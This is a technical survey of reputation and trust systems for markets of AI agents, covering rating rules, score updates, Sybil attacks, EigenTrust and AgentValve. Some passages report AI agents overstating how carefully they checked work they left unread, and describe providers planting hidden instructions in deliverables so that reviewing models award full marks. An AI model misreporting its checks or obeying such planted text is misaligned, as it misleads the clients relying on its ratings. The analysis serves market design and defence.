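Some of the problems with human ratings look easy to solve when agents do the rating. An agent does not forget to rate or find it tedious, so a market could expect a report on every task. The report can also include facts logged by a program, such as when the file arrived and how many pages it had. In many of these markets clients pay first, as they did on eBay, so providers risk little and have little need to rate clients. Dropping those ratings removes the simplest form of retaliation.

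AI agents can still face pressure to give generous ratings. A provider can read a client's whole rating history before accepting a job and refuse any client that has given a score below 90. On eBay this would have taken hours, because the site offered no way to search for negative ratings. A client that often hires from a small group of specialists, or sometimes sells its own services to them, has a reason to rate them generously even if it isn't worried about hurting feelings. Its principal may also have told it to avoid disputes.

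The client may also be unable to judge the work. The importer's agent can check that all forty pages are there, but not whether clause 17 is right. The agent may also overstate how carefully it checked, as agents did in Smyth and colleagues' experiment after leaving files unread.

Leniency can make ratings far less useful even if nobody is dishonest. If one translator is right 92% of the time and another 55%, and raters notice every mistake, a client needs 15 ratings per agent to tell them apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If raters instead accept 80% of faulty translations, the translators' apparent success rates rise to 98.4% and 91%, and the client needs 84 ratings per agent.

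More ratings will not help if all the raters make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong agreed on the answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n ratings carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

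n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in a hundred ratings have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average is about as accurate as the average of five independent ratings. Human customers have blind spots too, but they are usually less likely to share them than agents that run on the same model.

A provider could exploit this by hiding an instruction in the translation for any reviewing model to award full marks, or by learning which polished style a popular model rates highly and writing in it. The same trick then works on every client that uses that model, whereas a human seller has to win over customers one at a time.

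In the ERC-8004 registries, a client agent can post a score with tags and a link to a longer report, which may include proof of payment but does not have to. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the check only compares addresses, so an owner can get around it by using a second address. The owner could then publish a detailed, plausible report on, for example, a translation that nobody ordered, paying only the blockchain transaction fee.

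### Rules for collecting ratings

Only a client that paid for the task should be able to rate it, and only once. The comparison between Expedia and TripAdvisor suggests that this rule stops the cheapest fakes. It does not stop a principal from hiring its own provider, because the payment moves between the principal's own accounts. Each fake rating then costs the principal only the money that goes to someone else, such as the market's fee. With a 5% fee, fifty fake ratings on $20 jobs cost $50, and without a fee they cost almost nothing. Weighting each rating in proportion to the fee paid would keep a principal from saving money by inventing fifty one-cent jobs instead.

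An agent's score as a provider should exclude ratings it earned as a client. Otherwise, the agent can build a good record by buying services, as eBay's users could by buying goods.

Clients should be asked questions with factual answers, such as whether the file arrived before the deadline, whether every page is there, and which errors they found and where. These questions hold their meaning better than a single score from 0 to 100, which invites inflation because nobody knows what 90 means and the meaning changes as the average rises. The client should also state how it checked the work, and with which model, so that others can recognise when a hundred reports rest on the same judgement. It should be able to answer "not able to judge" without this counting as praise. It also needs to be able to add a correction, because an error in a contract may surface months later. A right to cancel ratings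 by mutual agreement would let providers pressure clients into withdrawing bad ratings, as sellers could on eBay.

If both sides rate each other, neither should see the other's rating before giving its own. This is possible even on a public blockchain, where anyone can read everything. Each side first publishes a hash, which is a code calculated from its rating and a long random number. Nobody can work out the rating from the hash. After the deadline, both sides publish their ratings and random numbers, and anyone can recalculate the hashes to check that the ratings haven't changed. One side might refuse to publish its rating after seeing the other's, so each should leave a deposit that it loses if it doesn't publish.

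If only clients rate, the remaining danger is that a provider identifies a critic and later refuses its tasks. The labour market reduced that risk by releasing ratings in batches. On a blockchain, the rater's address would identify it unless the payment service gave each paying client an anonymous token for one rating, using the kind of blind signature that Friedman and Resnick proposed for identities. The provider would then know only that, say, one of its last ten clients was unhappy. But anonymity would also keep anyone from tracing ratings to a principal that praises its own agents. A market with few honest clients per provider gains little from anonymity and should probably keep raters identifiable.

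A missing rating is more suspicious from a program that can rate every task than from a person, though it may only mean that the client program crashed. A market should at least publish the number of paid tasks next to the number of ratings, so that a provider with 45 successes in 100 tasks is not mistaken for one with 45 in 45.

Counting every unrated task as a failure would give rivals a new way to lower a provider's score. Suppose a provider has 80 good ratings from 100 jobs at $20 each. A rival could order fifty single-page jobs at 50 cents each, rate none of them, and lower the provider's effective percentage from 80% to 53% for $25. If the market weights jobs by price, the same attack lowers it only to 79%.

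A refundable deposit addresses missing ratings more directly. The client pays an extra dollar with each job and gets it back when it files a report, whatever the report says. Some clients will then give a perfect score without checking the work, just to recover the dollar, and this does more harm than leaving no rating. Clients should therefore also get the deposit back if they honestly report that they were not able to judge the work.

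## Updating the score after each task

After the client agent reports on the translation, the market must use the report to update the provider's score. Designers disagree about how much one result should change the score, what should count as a result, and which agent a failure should count against.

### Two rules applied to the same record

The exponential moving average mixes the old score with the newest result in fixed proportions. If it keeps 90% of the old score, the rule is:

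new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × result

Qi and colleagues update an agent's reputation by averaging its old score with its latest result, which runs from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for a perfect task. If the latest result gets 10% of the weight, an agent that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after one perfect task and to about 0.83 after ten. The starting score, which was only a guess, still has 35% of the weight after those ten tasks.

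Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, count successes and failures instead. Their score uses the same formula as the simplest prior distribution for newcomers, here with r for an agent's total positive feedback and s for its total negative feedback:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A beta reputation score is the share of tasks an agent has completed successfully, calculated as if it had one extra success and one extra failure. An agent that succeeds at all of its first ten tasks therefore scores 11/12, or about 0.92. The score is named after the beta distribution, which uses the totals of successes and failures to show how likely each possible success rate is.

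The totals can include fractions, so a rating of 85 out of 100 can add 0.85 to r and 0.15 to s. Jøsang and Ismail also let a market give more weight to feedback on expensive transactions. If a $20 job adds 1 to the totals, a 50-cent job might add 0.025.

The totals also show how much evidence supports the score. An agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks and another with 109 in 118 both score 0.92. But the first agent's true success rate is 95% likely to be above 0.76, while the second's is 95% likely to be above 0.87. A moving average stores only one number, so a client cannot tell whether a score of 0.83 came from ten tasks or a thousand.

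The table compares both rules on the same records. The last column adds forgetting to the Beta rule.

| Record | Moving average | Beta | Beta with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 successes | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 10 successes, then 1 failure | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 100 successes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 100 successes, then 1 failure | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 100 successes, then 10 failures | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

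A failure always lowers the score by a tenth under the moving average, but under the plain Beta rule it lowers the score less as the agent's record grows. This smaller drop is sensible if the failure was bad luck, but dangerous if the agent has changed, because the score will be slow to reflect the change.

### How quickly to forget

ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the Beta model assumes each participant has a fixed probability of success. An AI agent's probability of success can change suddenly when it switches to a different model. Suppose an agent that has succeeded in 90 of 100 tasks switches to a faulty model and fails every task after that. Under the plain Beta rule, its score falls below 0.5 after 81 failures, whereas a moving average that stands at 0.9 falls below 0.5 after six.

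Jøsang and Ismail remedy this by multiplying both totals by a forgetting factor before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the totals never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect agent cannot score above 11/12. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports the same ceiling for agents that negotiate with one another. In that design, a language model only counts the good and bad events in a transcript, and ordinary code calculates the score.

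After a few dozen tasks, the Beta score with this factor is (10 × moving average + 1) / 12. The two rules then rank agents in the same order, so the choice between them matters mainly for agents with short records. Forgetting also discards much of the Beta rule's information about the amount of evidence, since ten thousand tasks end up counting as ten.

A score that forgets old results faster responds sooner to changes in an agent's reliability but is less stable. The table shows this tradeoff for a moving average with three settings. The middle column gives the average number of tasks before the score reflects half of a lasting change in reliability. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score, a measure of its random swings, for an agent with a constant 90% success rate.

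| Share of old score kept | Tasks to register half of a change | Random swing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 7 | 0.07 |
| 98% | 34 | 0.03 |

At the fastest update setting, luck alone can easily put an agent that is right 80% of the time above one that is right 90% of the time. At the slowest setting, an agent that has become much worse keeps most of its good reputation for dozens of tasks.

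Kumal and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated a rule that expels agents for bad recent results. The rule took an average of 6.1 rounds to catch bad agents when it was based on each agent's last three tasks, and 48 rounds when it was based on the last twenty. Lowering the threshold for expulsion also made the rule faster, but at the lowest setting it expelled 13.2% of honest agents.

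A market can also reduce the weight of old results as time passes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, decays the Beta totals this way so that old reputation does not give permanent authority. This suits agents whose software changes even when they are idle. But it also lets a bad agent improve its score by waiting, unless the market prevents this, as with version changes. If the market halves both totals every month, the score of an agent with 20 successes in 100 tasks rises from 0.21 to 0.32 in five idle months.

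*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), a draft from the company SwarmSync.AI that expired in September 2026, uses a fixed 90-day window. It gives up to 400 points for browser tasks that a program has verified and up to 600 for payments that went through without a dispute or refund. It multiplies each success rate by a volume factor, which reaches its maximum at 100 browser tasks and 50 payments. An agent with ten browser tasks and ten payments, all successful, scores 160 out of 1,000.

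The volume factor stops a lucky beginner from ranking first, but it also means a busy agent can outrank a more reliable one. An agent with 50 browser tasks and 25 payments, all successful, scores 500. An agent with twice as many of each but a success rate of 60% scores 600. The Beta rule avoids this because more evidence moves the score towards the agent's real success rate. Stone's draft reports no experiment.

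### What counts as a result

Both rules use any number between 0 and 1 as if it were an accurate measure of how well the task was done. The number may come from an automated check, the client's rating, a judge model (a language model that marks the work) or other agents. Automated checks miss subtle errors, clients may be lenient, and judge models may miss the same errors as the provider.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a moving average with the Beta rule on the same answers from the same agents, with nearly identical feedback. Ten agents answered each question. A small judge model estimated the quality of every answer without seeing the correct answer, and the system updated the agents' scores. For later questions, the system took a weighted vote among the seven agents with the highest scores. The researchers used 100 questions of each kind, both with only honest agents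 and with up to three attackers.

| Share of questions right | Equal vote of all ten | Moving average | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no attack | 59.3% | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| Mathematics, attacked | 43.8% | 53.9% | 54.4% |
| Programming, no attack | 79.5% | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Programming, attacked | 51.8% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| Labelling emotions, no attack | 18.5% | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| Labelling emotions, attacked | 10.7% | 19.0% | 19.6% |

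The choice of rule changed accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points, far less than the choice of whether to use reputation at all. Reputation helped greatly against attackers, but among honest agents it lowered accuracy in mathematics and programming. In mathematics, seven agents picked at random reached 56.3%, slightly more than the seven with the best scores. The judge's estimates there were evidently too poor for any averaging rule to identify the agents that were better at mathematics.

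A result often has to combine quality with speed. Qi and colleagues use a weighted sum:

result = α × quality + δ × (1 − delay)

The two weights add up to 1, and delay is the time taken divided by the time allowed. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, perfect work delivered at the deadline earns only 0.70, while a worthless file delivered immediately earns 0.30. The formula therefore penalises a provider for using time the client allowed. Kumal and colleagues subtract nothing for delay until the deadline has passed, then increase the penalty until the work has taken twice the time allowed.

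Adding quality and punctuality into one score also hides which of them was the problem. An importer with a customs deadline tomorrow would care more about delay than one with a month to spare, so it is better for a market to publish the two scores separately and let clients combine them.

### DRF: agents that mark each other's work

DRF, a system by Lou and colleagues, bases its results on peer ratings. In each round, every selected agent proposes a solution and then rates the others' solutions. DRF weights each rating by a softmax of the raters' reputations.

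This gives good agents only slightly more say. If three markers have reputations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their shares are 47%, 32% and 21%. Jøsang and Ismail's formula discounts feedback much more heavily. It gives no weight to feedback from a rater with no record, and counts a single positive report from a rater with three good and three bad reports as 0.29 of a report. Both methods rest on the assumption that an agent which does good work also marks fairly, which may not be true of a rival.

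DRF compares an agent's combined mark with a threshold that the designers set for the task. If the mark reaches the threshold, reputation rises:

new reputation = old + α × mark × (1 − old)

With the default α of 0.1 and a perfect mark, this update is the same as the moving average described above. With lower marks, reputation still climbs towards 1 as long as every mark passes. Suppose the pass threshold is 0.6, and one agent always earns 0.65 and another 0.95. After thirty tasks, DRF would give them nearly equal scores of 0.93 and 0.97, while the moving average would give them 0.64 and 0.93.

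If the mark falls short, the printed formula is:

new reputation = old − β × mark × old

With this formula, an agent loses less reputation the worse its mark is. If β is 0.1, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a mark of 0.5 and nothing for a mark of zero. According to the paper's text, however, lower marks bring larger losses, so the formula may be another misprint. Replacing "mark" with "1 − mark" would give the intended effect.

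In a test with 30 programming problems, the reputations of strong agents rose, those of weak agents fell, and those of middling agents fluctuated. On logic puzzles with 18 agents, DRF reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the best rival system. All the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and differed only in whether they were instructed to work at low, medium or high ability. The printed instruction for marking includes no ability level and requires every agent to be strict. Even agents told to answer badly therefore seem to have marked honestly. If so, the experiment does not show how well DRF works when markers are dishonest.

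Evidence from human workers suggests that peer ratings can be informative. *Crowd Guilds* (2016) describes a two-week field experiment with 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Peer ratings predicted workers' accuracy on tasks with known answers better than did the share of their past work that clients had accepted. Workers also rated more accurately and less generously when the system attached their own reputation to their ratings. A market of agents could copy this by scoring each rater on how well its ratings agree with later, more careful checks.

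Some designs have no shared score. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own Beta estimates of its peers. It updates them from the work it receives and from other agents' reports, after judging how credible those reports are. An agent with many repeat dealings can form good estimates this way, but the importer, with a single contract, has no experience of its own and must rely on other agents' reports.

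### DART: a score with a history of failures

Kumal and colleagues start from a moving average in DART, their task-allocation system, but subtract two penalties from each result:

new reputation = η × old + (1 − η) × (performance − κ × failure rate − μ × recent anomalies)

Here η is the share of the old score that the system keeps, and κ and μ set the size of the penalties. Performance combines success, a quality mark from the older model GPT-4o, an independent check, the match between the agent's skills and the task, and lateness. The failure rate covers the agent's whole history. The recent anomalies term is the average of a warning score over the agent's last few tasks (five in the main tests). The system limits the final score to between 0 and 1.

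A failure therefore counts immediately as a bad performance, for the next few tasks as an anomaly, and permanently in the failure rate. Suppose κ and μ are both 0.5, and two agents perform at 0.9 with recent anomalies of 0.1. If the first has failed 5% of all its tasks and the second 30%, the first agent's reputation moves towards 0.825 and the second's towards 0.70. An agent with 30 failures in 100 tasks would need 500 successes in a row to bring its failure rate down to 5%.

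This makes a steady record valuable, but the score no longer estimates how likely the next task is to succeed. For a long time after an agent fixes its problem, its score will understate its reliability. A client that wants to predict the next result would learn more from a plain average shown with the agent's failure history.

The penalties lower scores quickly. In the simulation with malicious agents, the score of the agent that corrupted all its work fell from 0.50 to 0.057 in two rounds. A moving average that keeps 90% of the old score at each update would need 21 complete failures in a row to fall that far. The system expelled this agent after two rounds, one that corrupted 70% of its work after 11 rounds, and one that corrupted 60% after 20.

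The trials do not show how much the history of failures contributes to DART's success, because no version removed that term alone. Removing anomaly detection lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 91.6%, a difference smaller than the typical spread between runs. DART stores its scores on a blockchain but still uses a central orchestrator, a program that divides up the work and has each output checked. In an open market, someone else would have to do the checking.

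### AgentReputation: counting checks by their strength

DART checks every task in much the same way, but in an open market one client may run an automatic scan while another pays an expert. AgentReputation, by Chishti and colleagues, proposes that each result carry a record of how it was checked. The record lists the agent, the task, the method, the strength of the method, the outcome, the time and any later dispute. For program code, an automatic scan ranks below running tests, which ranks below a hostile review by an expert.

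AgentReputation gives the example of choosing an agent to audit the security of a financial program that handles $10 million. One candidate has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, which automatic scanners checked. The other has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. AgentReputation ignores the debugging record and favours the second candidate.

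Under the Beta rule, the weights can change which candidate the client picks. Suppose the first candidate passed all ten scans. If a scan counts as much as an expert review, the first candidate scores 0.92 and the second 0.83, so the client picks the wrong one. Counting a scan a tenth as much lowers the first candidate's score to 0.67 and leaves the second's at 0.83.

Lower weights do not solve the problem entirely, because many low-weight checks can still add up to a high score. A thousand passed scans at a tenth of the weight would give a score of 0.99, and all of them would miss the same kinds of fault. If a scanner detects only one faulty audit in five, an agent that passes 92% of its scans does sound work 60% of the time. A market should therefore have experts recheck a sample of scanned work, estimate what share of faults each kind of check misses, and correct scores for it. Capping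 the total weight of scans would be a cruder alternative.

Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation but have not tested it. They rank the methods without giving numerical weights, and they list how to measure strength as an open problem. There is also no standard way yet to describe what a check covered in a form another program can read.

### One score or one for each kind of task

AgentReputation keeps a separate record, called a reputation card, for each type of work. Qi and colleagues go further and apply a moving average to every capability tag. After a task, each tag the task needed gets its own result, and the other tags keep their weights. A translation with fluent English but wrong legal terms could then raise "portuguese" and lower "legal-translation". However, somebody has to mark the two separately. If both tags receive the same overall mark, the legal errors also damage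 the agent's record in Portuguese.

An overall score misleads most when kinds of work differ in difficulty. In DART's trials, the scores of agents that operated computer systems rose from 0.50 to about 0.80, while the scores of those that answered questions from databases of linked facts fell repeatedly. An agent could protect its overall score by refusing hard jobs. *Atelier* (2016) describes a similar effect among human freelancers, whose concern for their ratings can discourage them from trying unfamiliar work. It also cites earlier work showing that a freelancer's reputation in web development does not carry over to graphic design.

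There is little evidence on how well an AI agent's overall reputation predicts its next result. For human workers, *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) found a correlation between reputation and task score of 0.25 on the freelance site Upwork and 0.21 on the programming contest site TopCoder. This means reputation accounted for about 6% and 4% of the variation in task scores. Almost everyone on Upwork had a high reputation, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Choosing workers with high reputations still gave better results on average than choosing at random.

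Splitting the record by tag also makes the measured success rates less precise. If an agent has 40 ratings spread evenly over eight tags, each tag has five. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the typical error in the measured success rate for each tag is then 13 percentage points, compared with 5 when all 40 ratings are pooled.

A market can compromise between these extremes by starting each tag's score from the agent's overall success rate. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 90% of its tasks but in only one of two legal translations. A separate Beta score for legal translation would be 0.50. If the market instead counts the overall rate as four imagined tasks, the score is (3.6 + 1) / 6, or 0.77. The overall rate matters less with each further legal translation. The number of imagined tasks should depend on how well success in one kind of work predicts success in another, which a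 market could measure from its own records.

### Who loses reputation when a chain fails

All these rules depend on knowing which agent did the work being scored. Suppose the agent the importer hired extracts the text from a scanned contract, pays a second agent to translate it, and pays a third to rebuild the tables. If each agent is right 85% of the time, the final result is right about 61% of the time, as calculated earlier, provided their errors are independent and none corrects another's mistakes.

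Three agents built on the same model may fail on the same contracts, which would bring their joint success rate closer to 85%. A proofreader can make a chain more reliable than its parts. If a translator is right 85% of the time, and the proofreader corrects 80% of its faulty translations without adding errors, 97% of the translations will be right.

When the contract comes back wrong, the importer sees only the final file. A chain of two agents with 95% success rates and one with 68% also succeeds 61% of the time, so the importer could not tell it from the first chain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in groups of agents that debate a question, where only the joint answer is visible, not what each agent contributed. The table shows the success rate each agent would appear to have in the long run under four rules.

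| Rule | Three agents at 85% | Two at 95%, one at 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the full blame | 61% each | 61% each |
| Everyone takes a third of the blame | 87% each | 87% each |
| Only the hired agent takes the blame | 61% for it, 100% for the others | 61% for it, 100% for the others |
| Someone checks each step | 85% each | 95%, 95% and 68% |

Sharing the blame equally is roughly accurate when all three agents are equally good. When one is weaker, its score falls too little and the others' scores fall too much. If the market shares credit in the same way, an agent that contributes nothing can build a reputation by joining successful teams.

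Checking each step is the only rule in the table that identifies the weak agent. DART's orchestrator has each output checked before passing it on, and DART stopped 99.3% of corrupted outputs in the simulation. In an open chain, the obvious checker is the agent that ordered the step. Each agent would then rate only those it hired, and the importer only the agent it hired.

Under this arrangement, the hired agent should bear the whole loss in the importer's rating, even if the translator made the mistake. The agent chose the translator, could have checked the work, and was paid for the result. The 61% is also the right number for the next client, because it shows how often hiring this agent ends well. The agent's score will rise if it finds better helpers.

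Under this arrangement, ratings can still be unfair further down the chain. A hired agent may give a translator garbled text and then rate it badly, or fail to notice a mistake that surfaces months later. Each agent should therefore sign what it received and what it delivered, so that someone can later find where the error first appeared. Qi and colleagues log these hand-overs on a blockchain. The log can prove that the translator delivered a particular file, but someone still has to read the file to find the mistake.

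If nobody checks the steps, a market can sometimes identify weak agents by comparing the results of different teams. Suppose agents A and B succeed together 90.25% of the time, while A with C and B with C each succeed 64.6% of the time. If errors are independent, A's success rate is √(0.9025 × 0.646 / 0.646), or 95%. B's is the same, and C's is 0.646 / 0.95, or 68%. This method requires many tasks in varied teams, and every agent has to disclose whom it hired. An agent that keeps its helpers secret can still take the job, but it then takes all the blame if the job fails.

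## Limiting the influence of fake identities

These update rules all treat each identity that gives a rating as a separate party, so under most of them a principal with fifty Sybil identities can outvote the honest clients. A market can try to keep fake identities out or calculate trust in a way that makes them useless.

### Why strangers cannot prove that they are separate

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved how hard it is to keep fake identities out of a system. In its model, participants know each other only through messages. An honest participant presents one identity, while an attacker presents as many as it can. These assumptions otherwise favour the defenders, because every message arrives and attackers cannot jam the network.

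If no trusted authority vouches for anyone, two identities can show that they are separate only by doing something together that one participant could not do alone. A tester might send each identity a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and demand every answer within a minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as fifty participants.
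- If the tests take place at different times, an attacker can pass them one after another and create any number of identities.
- If participants accept anyone whom ten accepted identities vouch for, ten attackers can vouch for any number of fakes.
- If honest participants do not coordinate the timing of their tests, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest participants, that makes 100 identities.

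The tests therefore work only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and more vouchers are required than there are attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large network. An agent market does not meet the first condition, since one principal may rent a thousand times as much computing power as another.

The alternative is an authority that certifies identities, and a system may depend on one without its designers noticing. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses, for example, relies on the organisations that hand out those addresses. Agent cards similarly rely on the companies that sell web domains, but a principal can buy fifty domains.

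### Why a rule that treats everyone alike fails

In a market that cannot keep fake identities out, no symmetric rule for calculating scores can prevent them from gaining an advantage, as Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged, so scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on whose ratings they are.

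Suppose an attacker, M, has a low score in a market where the best translator, T, has the highest. The argument runs as follows:

1. M creates a fake copy of every agent in the market, including itself.
2. The copies rate each other exactly as the originals did. If A gave T a rating of 95, the copy of A gives the copy of T a 95.
3. The record now consists of two identical halves with no ratings between them.
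4. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish the halves, so it must give T and the copy of T the same score.
5. M controls the copy of T, so M now has an identity that ties for first place.

The only symmetric rules to which this argument doesn't apply give everyone the same score, which makes them useless. Copying a whole market takes many identities, but a stronger theorem in the lecture notes *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) shows that no symmetric rule is safe in every market, even if the attacker can add only one identity.

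The two halves do differ, because the real clients are all in the original half. Suppose the importer's agent starts from providers it has hired itself, moves on to the agents those providers rate well, and continues outwards. It never reaches the copies, because no real agent has rated any of them. To connect the halves, M would have to earn a good rating from an honest agent. For this reason, some rules that measure trust outward from a chosen starting point resist Sybil identities, as Cheng and Friedman showed.

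One such rule is maximum flow. It treats ratings as pipes of different widths, and an agent's score is the most that could flow to it from the starting point. Fake identities cannot raise the score of the agent behind them, because everything they receive has to come through the same pipes from honest agents.

According to Loiseau, an attacker can still improve its rank under maximum flow. Suppose A receives 5 units directly from the client, while B receives 4 directly and 3 more through A. B leads 7 to 5. If A withdraws its trust in B, B falls to 4 and A takes the lead with its score still at 5.

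The PathRank rule also prevents this. It ranks agents by the length of their shortest trust path from the starting point, so any agent whose shortest path runs through A already ranks below A. But it ignores evidence outside that path, so one strong recommendation can count for as much as thirty.

Rules of this kind don't produce a single public score, because each client has its own starting point. They also shift the cold start problem to clients. The importer's agent has hired nobody yet, so it must use the starting point of someone it trusts.

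### EigenTrust and rings of mutual praise

EigenTrust gives every member the same starting points. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered requests with fake or damaged files.

Each member calculates its local trust in every other member, which is the number of good downloads from that member minus the number of bad ones. It replaces negative results with zero, then divides each result by the total. The scores each member gives therefore add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by giving very high ratings. The method can't distinguish a member that has sent ten bad files from a stranger, since both get zero.

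The system then passes trust from member to member:

new trust in a member = (1 − a) × trust passed on by its raters + a × its starting trust

Each rater divides its own trust among other members in proportion to its local trust in them, so a good rating from a trusted member counts for more. At the start, only a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers, have any trust. A member that trusts nobody passes all its trust to these pre-trusted members. The system repeats the calculation until the trust scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

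In an example market, P is the only pre-trusted agent, A and B are two other honest agents, and *a* is 0.2. P divides its trust equally between A and B. A trusts only P. B gives 90% of its trust to P and the other 10% to M, which once did a good job for it. M and its fake identities give all their trust to each other. The table shows how much of the market's total trust M and its fakes hold in this case and in some variations.

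| Who gets the starting trust | Ratings of the attacker | Attacker's share of all trust |
|---|---|---|
| P | no honest agent trusts M | 0% |
| P | B trusts M, which has no fakes and trusts nobody | 1.7% |
| P | B trusts M, which has one or more fakes | 8.2% |
| everyone equally | no honest agent trusts M, which has 49 fakes | 94% |
| nobody (a = 0) | B trusts M, which has one or more fakes | 100% in the end |

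When the starting trust goes only to P, a ring of agents that praise one another cannot create trust, but it can retain trust that would otherwise return to P. With a at 0.2, each unit of trust that enters the ring stays an average of five rounds, so a ring of any size multiplies the trust it receives from outside by at most five. If M exchanges trust with every fake, M's own share is 4.5% whether it has one fake or fifty, while A and B have about 20% each.

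When every identity gets an equal share of the starting trust, the rule is symmetric, and fifty identities that no honest agent has ever rated outweigh the three honest agents. This is why Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential.

In the EigenTrust simulations, malicious members made up as much as 70% of the network. When 40% of members were malicious and praised each other in a ring, 87% of downloads were bad if members chose their sources at random. Under EigenTrust the share fell to about 10%, and honest members' mistakes accounted for part of that.

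Two other attacks worked better. In the first, some of the attacker's identities acted as spies. They sent only good files, then passed the trust they had earned to identities that sent only bad ones. The spies needed to send about 400 good files for the group to spread 5,000 bad ones. In the second, every identity sent a mixture of good and bad files, and the group needed to send more than 1,000 good files to spread the same number of bad ones. A principal could use the spy attack in an agent market by running a few excellent translation agents that give top ratings to its worthless ones.

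The second attack exploits the help that EigenTrust gives newcomers. Members normally choose sources in proportion to trust, but 10% of the time they pick one whose trust score is zero. An attacker who creates thousands of new identities can receive nearly all of these requests, leaving almost none for honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new member solve a puzzle that computers cannot, such as reading distorted text. That would not suit an agent market, where honest newcomers are also computer programs.

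EigenTrust also needs someone to choose the pre-trusted members. If one of them joins a colluding ring, the ring receives starting trust directly. In effect, the group that picks these members is a small central authority. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off among resisting Sybil identities, doing without trusted parties and suiting many kinds of market. Its design tolerates fake identities but limits what they can gain by weakening trust as it passes from one agent to the next.

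### AgentValve: trust as a spending limit

A client can't tell how much money it can safely send an agent just from knowing that the agent holds 8% of a market's trust. AgentValve, a payment system that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures trust as an amount of money instead. It adapts a maximum-flow design that Post, Shah and Mislove proposed in 2011 for centrally run online marketplaces.

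In AgentValve, a link from one agent to another has a capacity, which is the amount the first agent is willing to put at risk on the second. A client can pay a provider only if one or more chains of links between them have enough free capacity. Suppose E wants to pay C $5, E trusts B, and B trusts C. The payment then goes through these steps:

1. E finds the route E–B–C with a search program, which anyone can run.
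2. A program on the blockchain checks that both links have at least $5 of free capacity. If the route is wrong or out of date, the payment fails and nothing changes.
3. In a single operation, the program sends $5 directly to C and reserves $5 of capacity on each link. No other payment can use this capacity for now.
4. E rates the work. A positive rating frees the capacity and adds $5 to a direct link from E to C. A neutral rating only frees the capacity. A negative rating permanently removes $5 from both links.
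5. If E gives no rating by the deadline, AgentValve treats the rating as neutral.

A negative rating reduces the amount that E and B can later lose to C, which also penalises B for having trusted C. It does not return E's money.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the protection with a dishonest principal that controls several identities. Two links lead from honest agents to this group, each with a capacity of 10. The identities trust each other with capacities of 1,000, but a payment from any honest agent to any of them must cross one of the two links. Honest agents can therefore have at most 20 at risk at any moment, however many fake identities the principal adds. If they already have 12 in unrated payments to the group, only 8 more can go through. If the group steals all 20 and the clients give negative ratings, both links disappear.

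This limit caps how much the group can steal at any one time, not how much it can steal in total. If the group does $30 of honest work, satisfied clients give it $30 of new capacity, and it can then steal $50. The limit also depends on clients noticing a fraud before the deadline. If the importer discovers a faulty clause months later, AgentValve has already freed the capacity, and the same provider can cheat again through the same links. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

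All trust in AgentValve begins with agents called TrustRoots, which receive capacity when the system starts. A new provider buys its first capacity from a TrustRoot with the non-refundable fee described earlier, so a principal that wants to steal $20 this way must first pay $20. A new client can make its first payment through a TrustRoot if the TrustRoot has enough capacity towards the provider. The proofs assume that every TrustRoot is honest, so AgentValve, like EigenTrust, depends on whoever chooses the first trusted agents.

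Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a trust network built from Ethereum payments made between 29 January and 2 August 2026. They kept only successful payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents, which left 12,527 payments among 1,055 owners, and assumed every payer had been satisfied. They then marked five parts of the network as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each.

The amount at risk stayed at the original limit in every case. Under two simpler rules, which set spending limits by the number or value of positive reports, 10,000 identities multiplied it by 10,000. Mathematically, identities placed behind a limit cannot change it, so the result confirms that the software follows the mathematics. A real attacker would try to raise the limit by tricking honest agents into extending more trust, but the test included no honest agents who could be tricked.

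### Attacks on honest agents' trust

AgentValve also lets dishonest clients harm honest agents, because a negative rating destroys capacity along the whole route. An attacker could send a payment through several honest agents, rate good work negatively, and leave those agents unable to pay each other.

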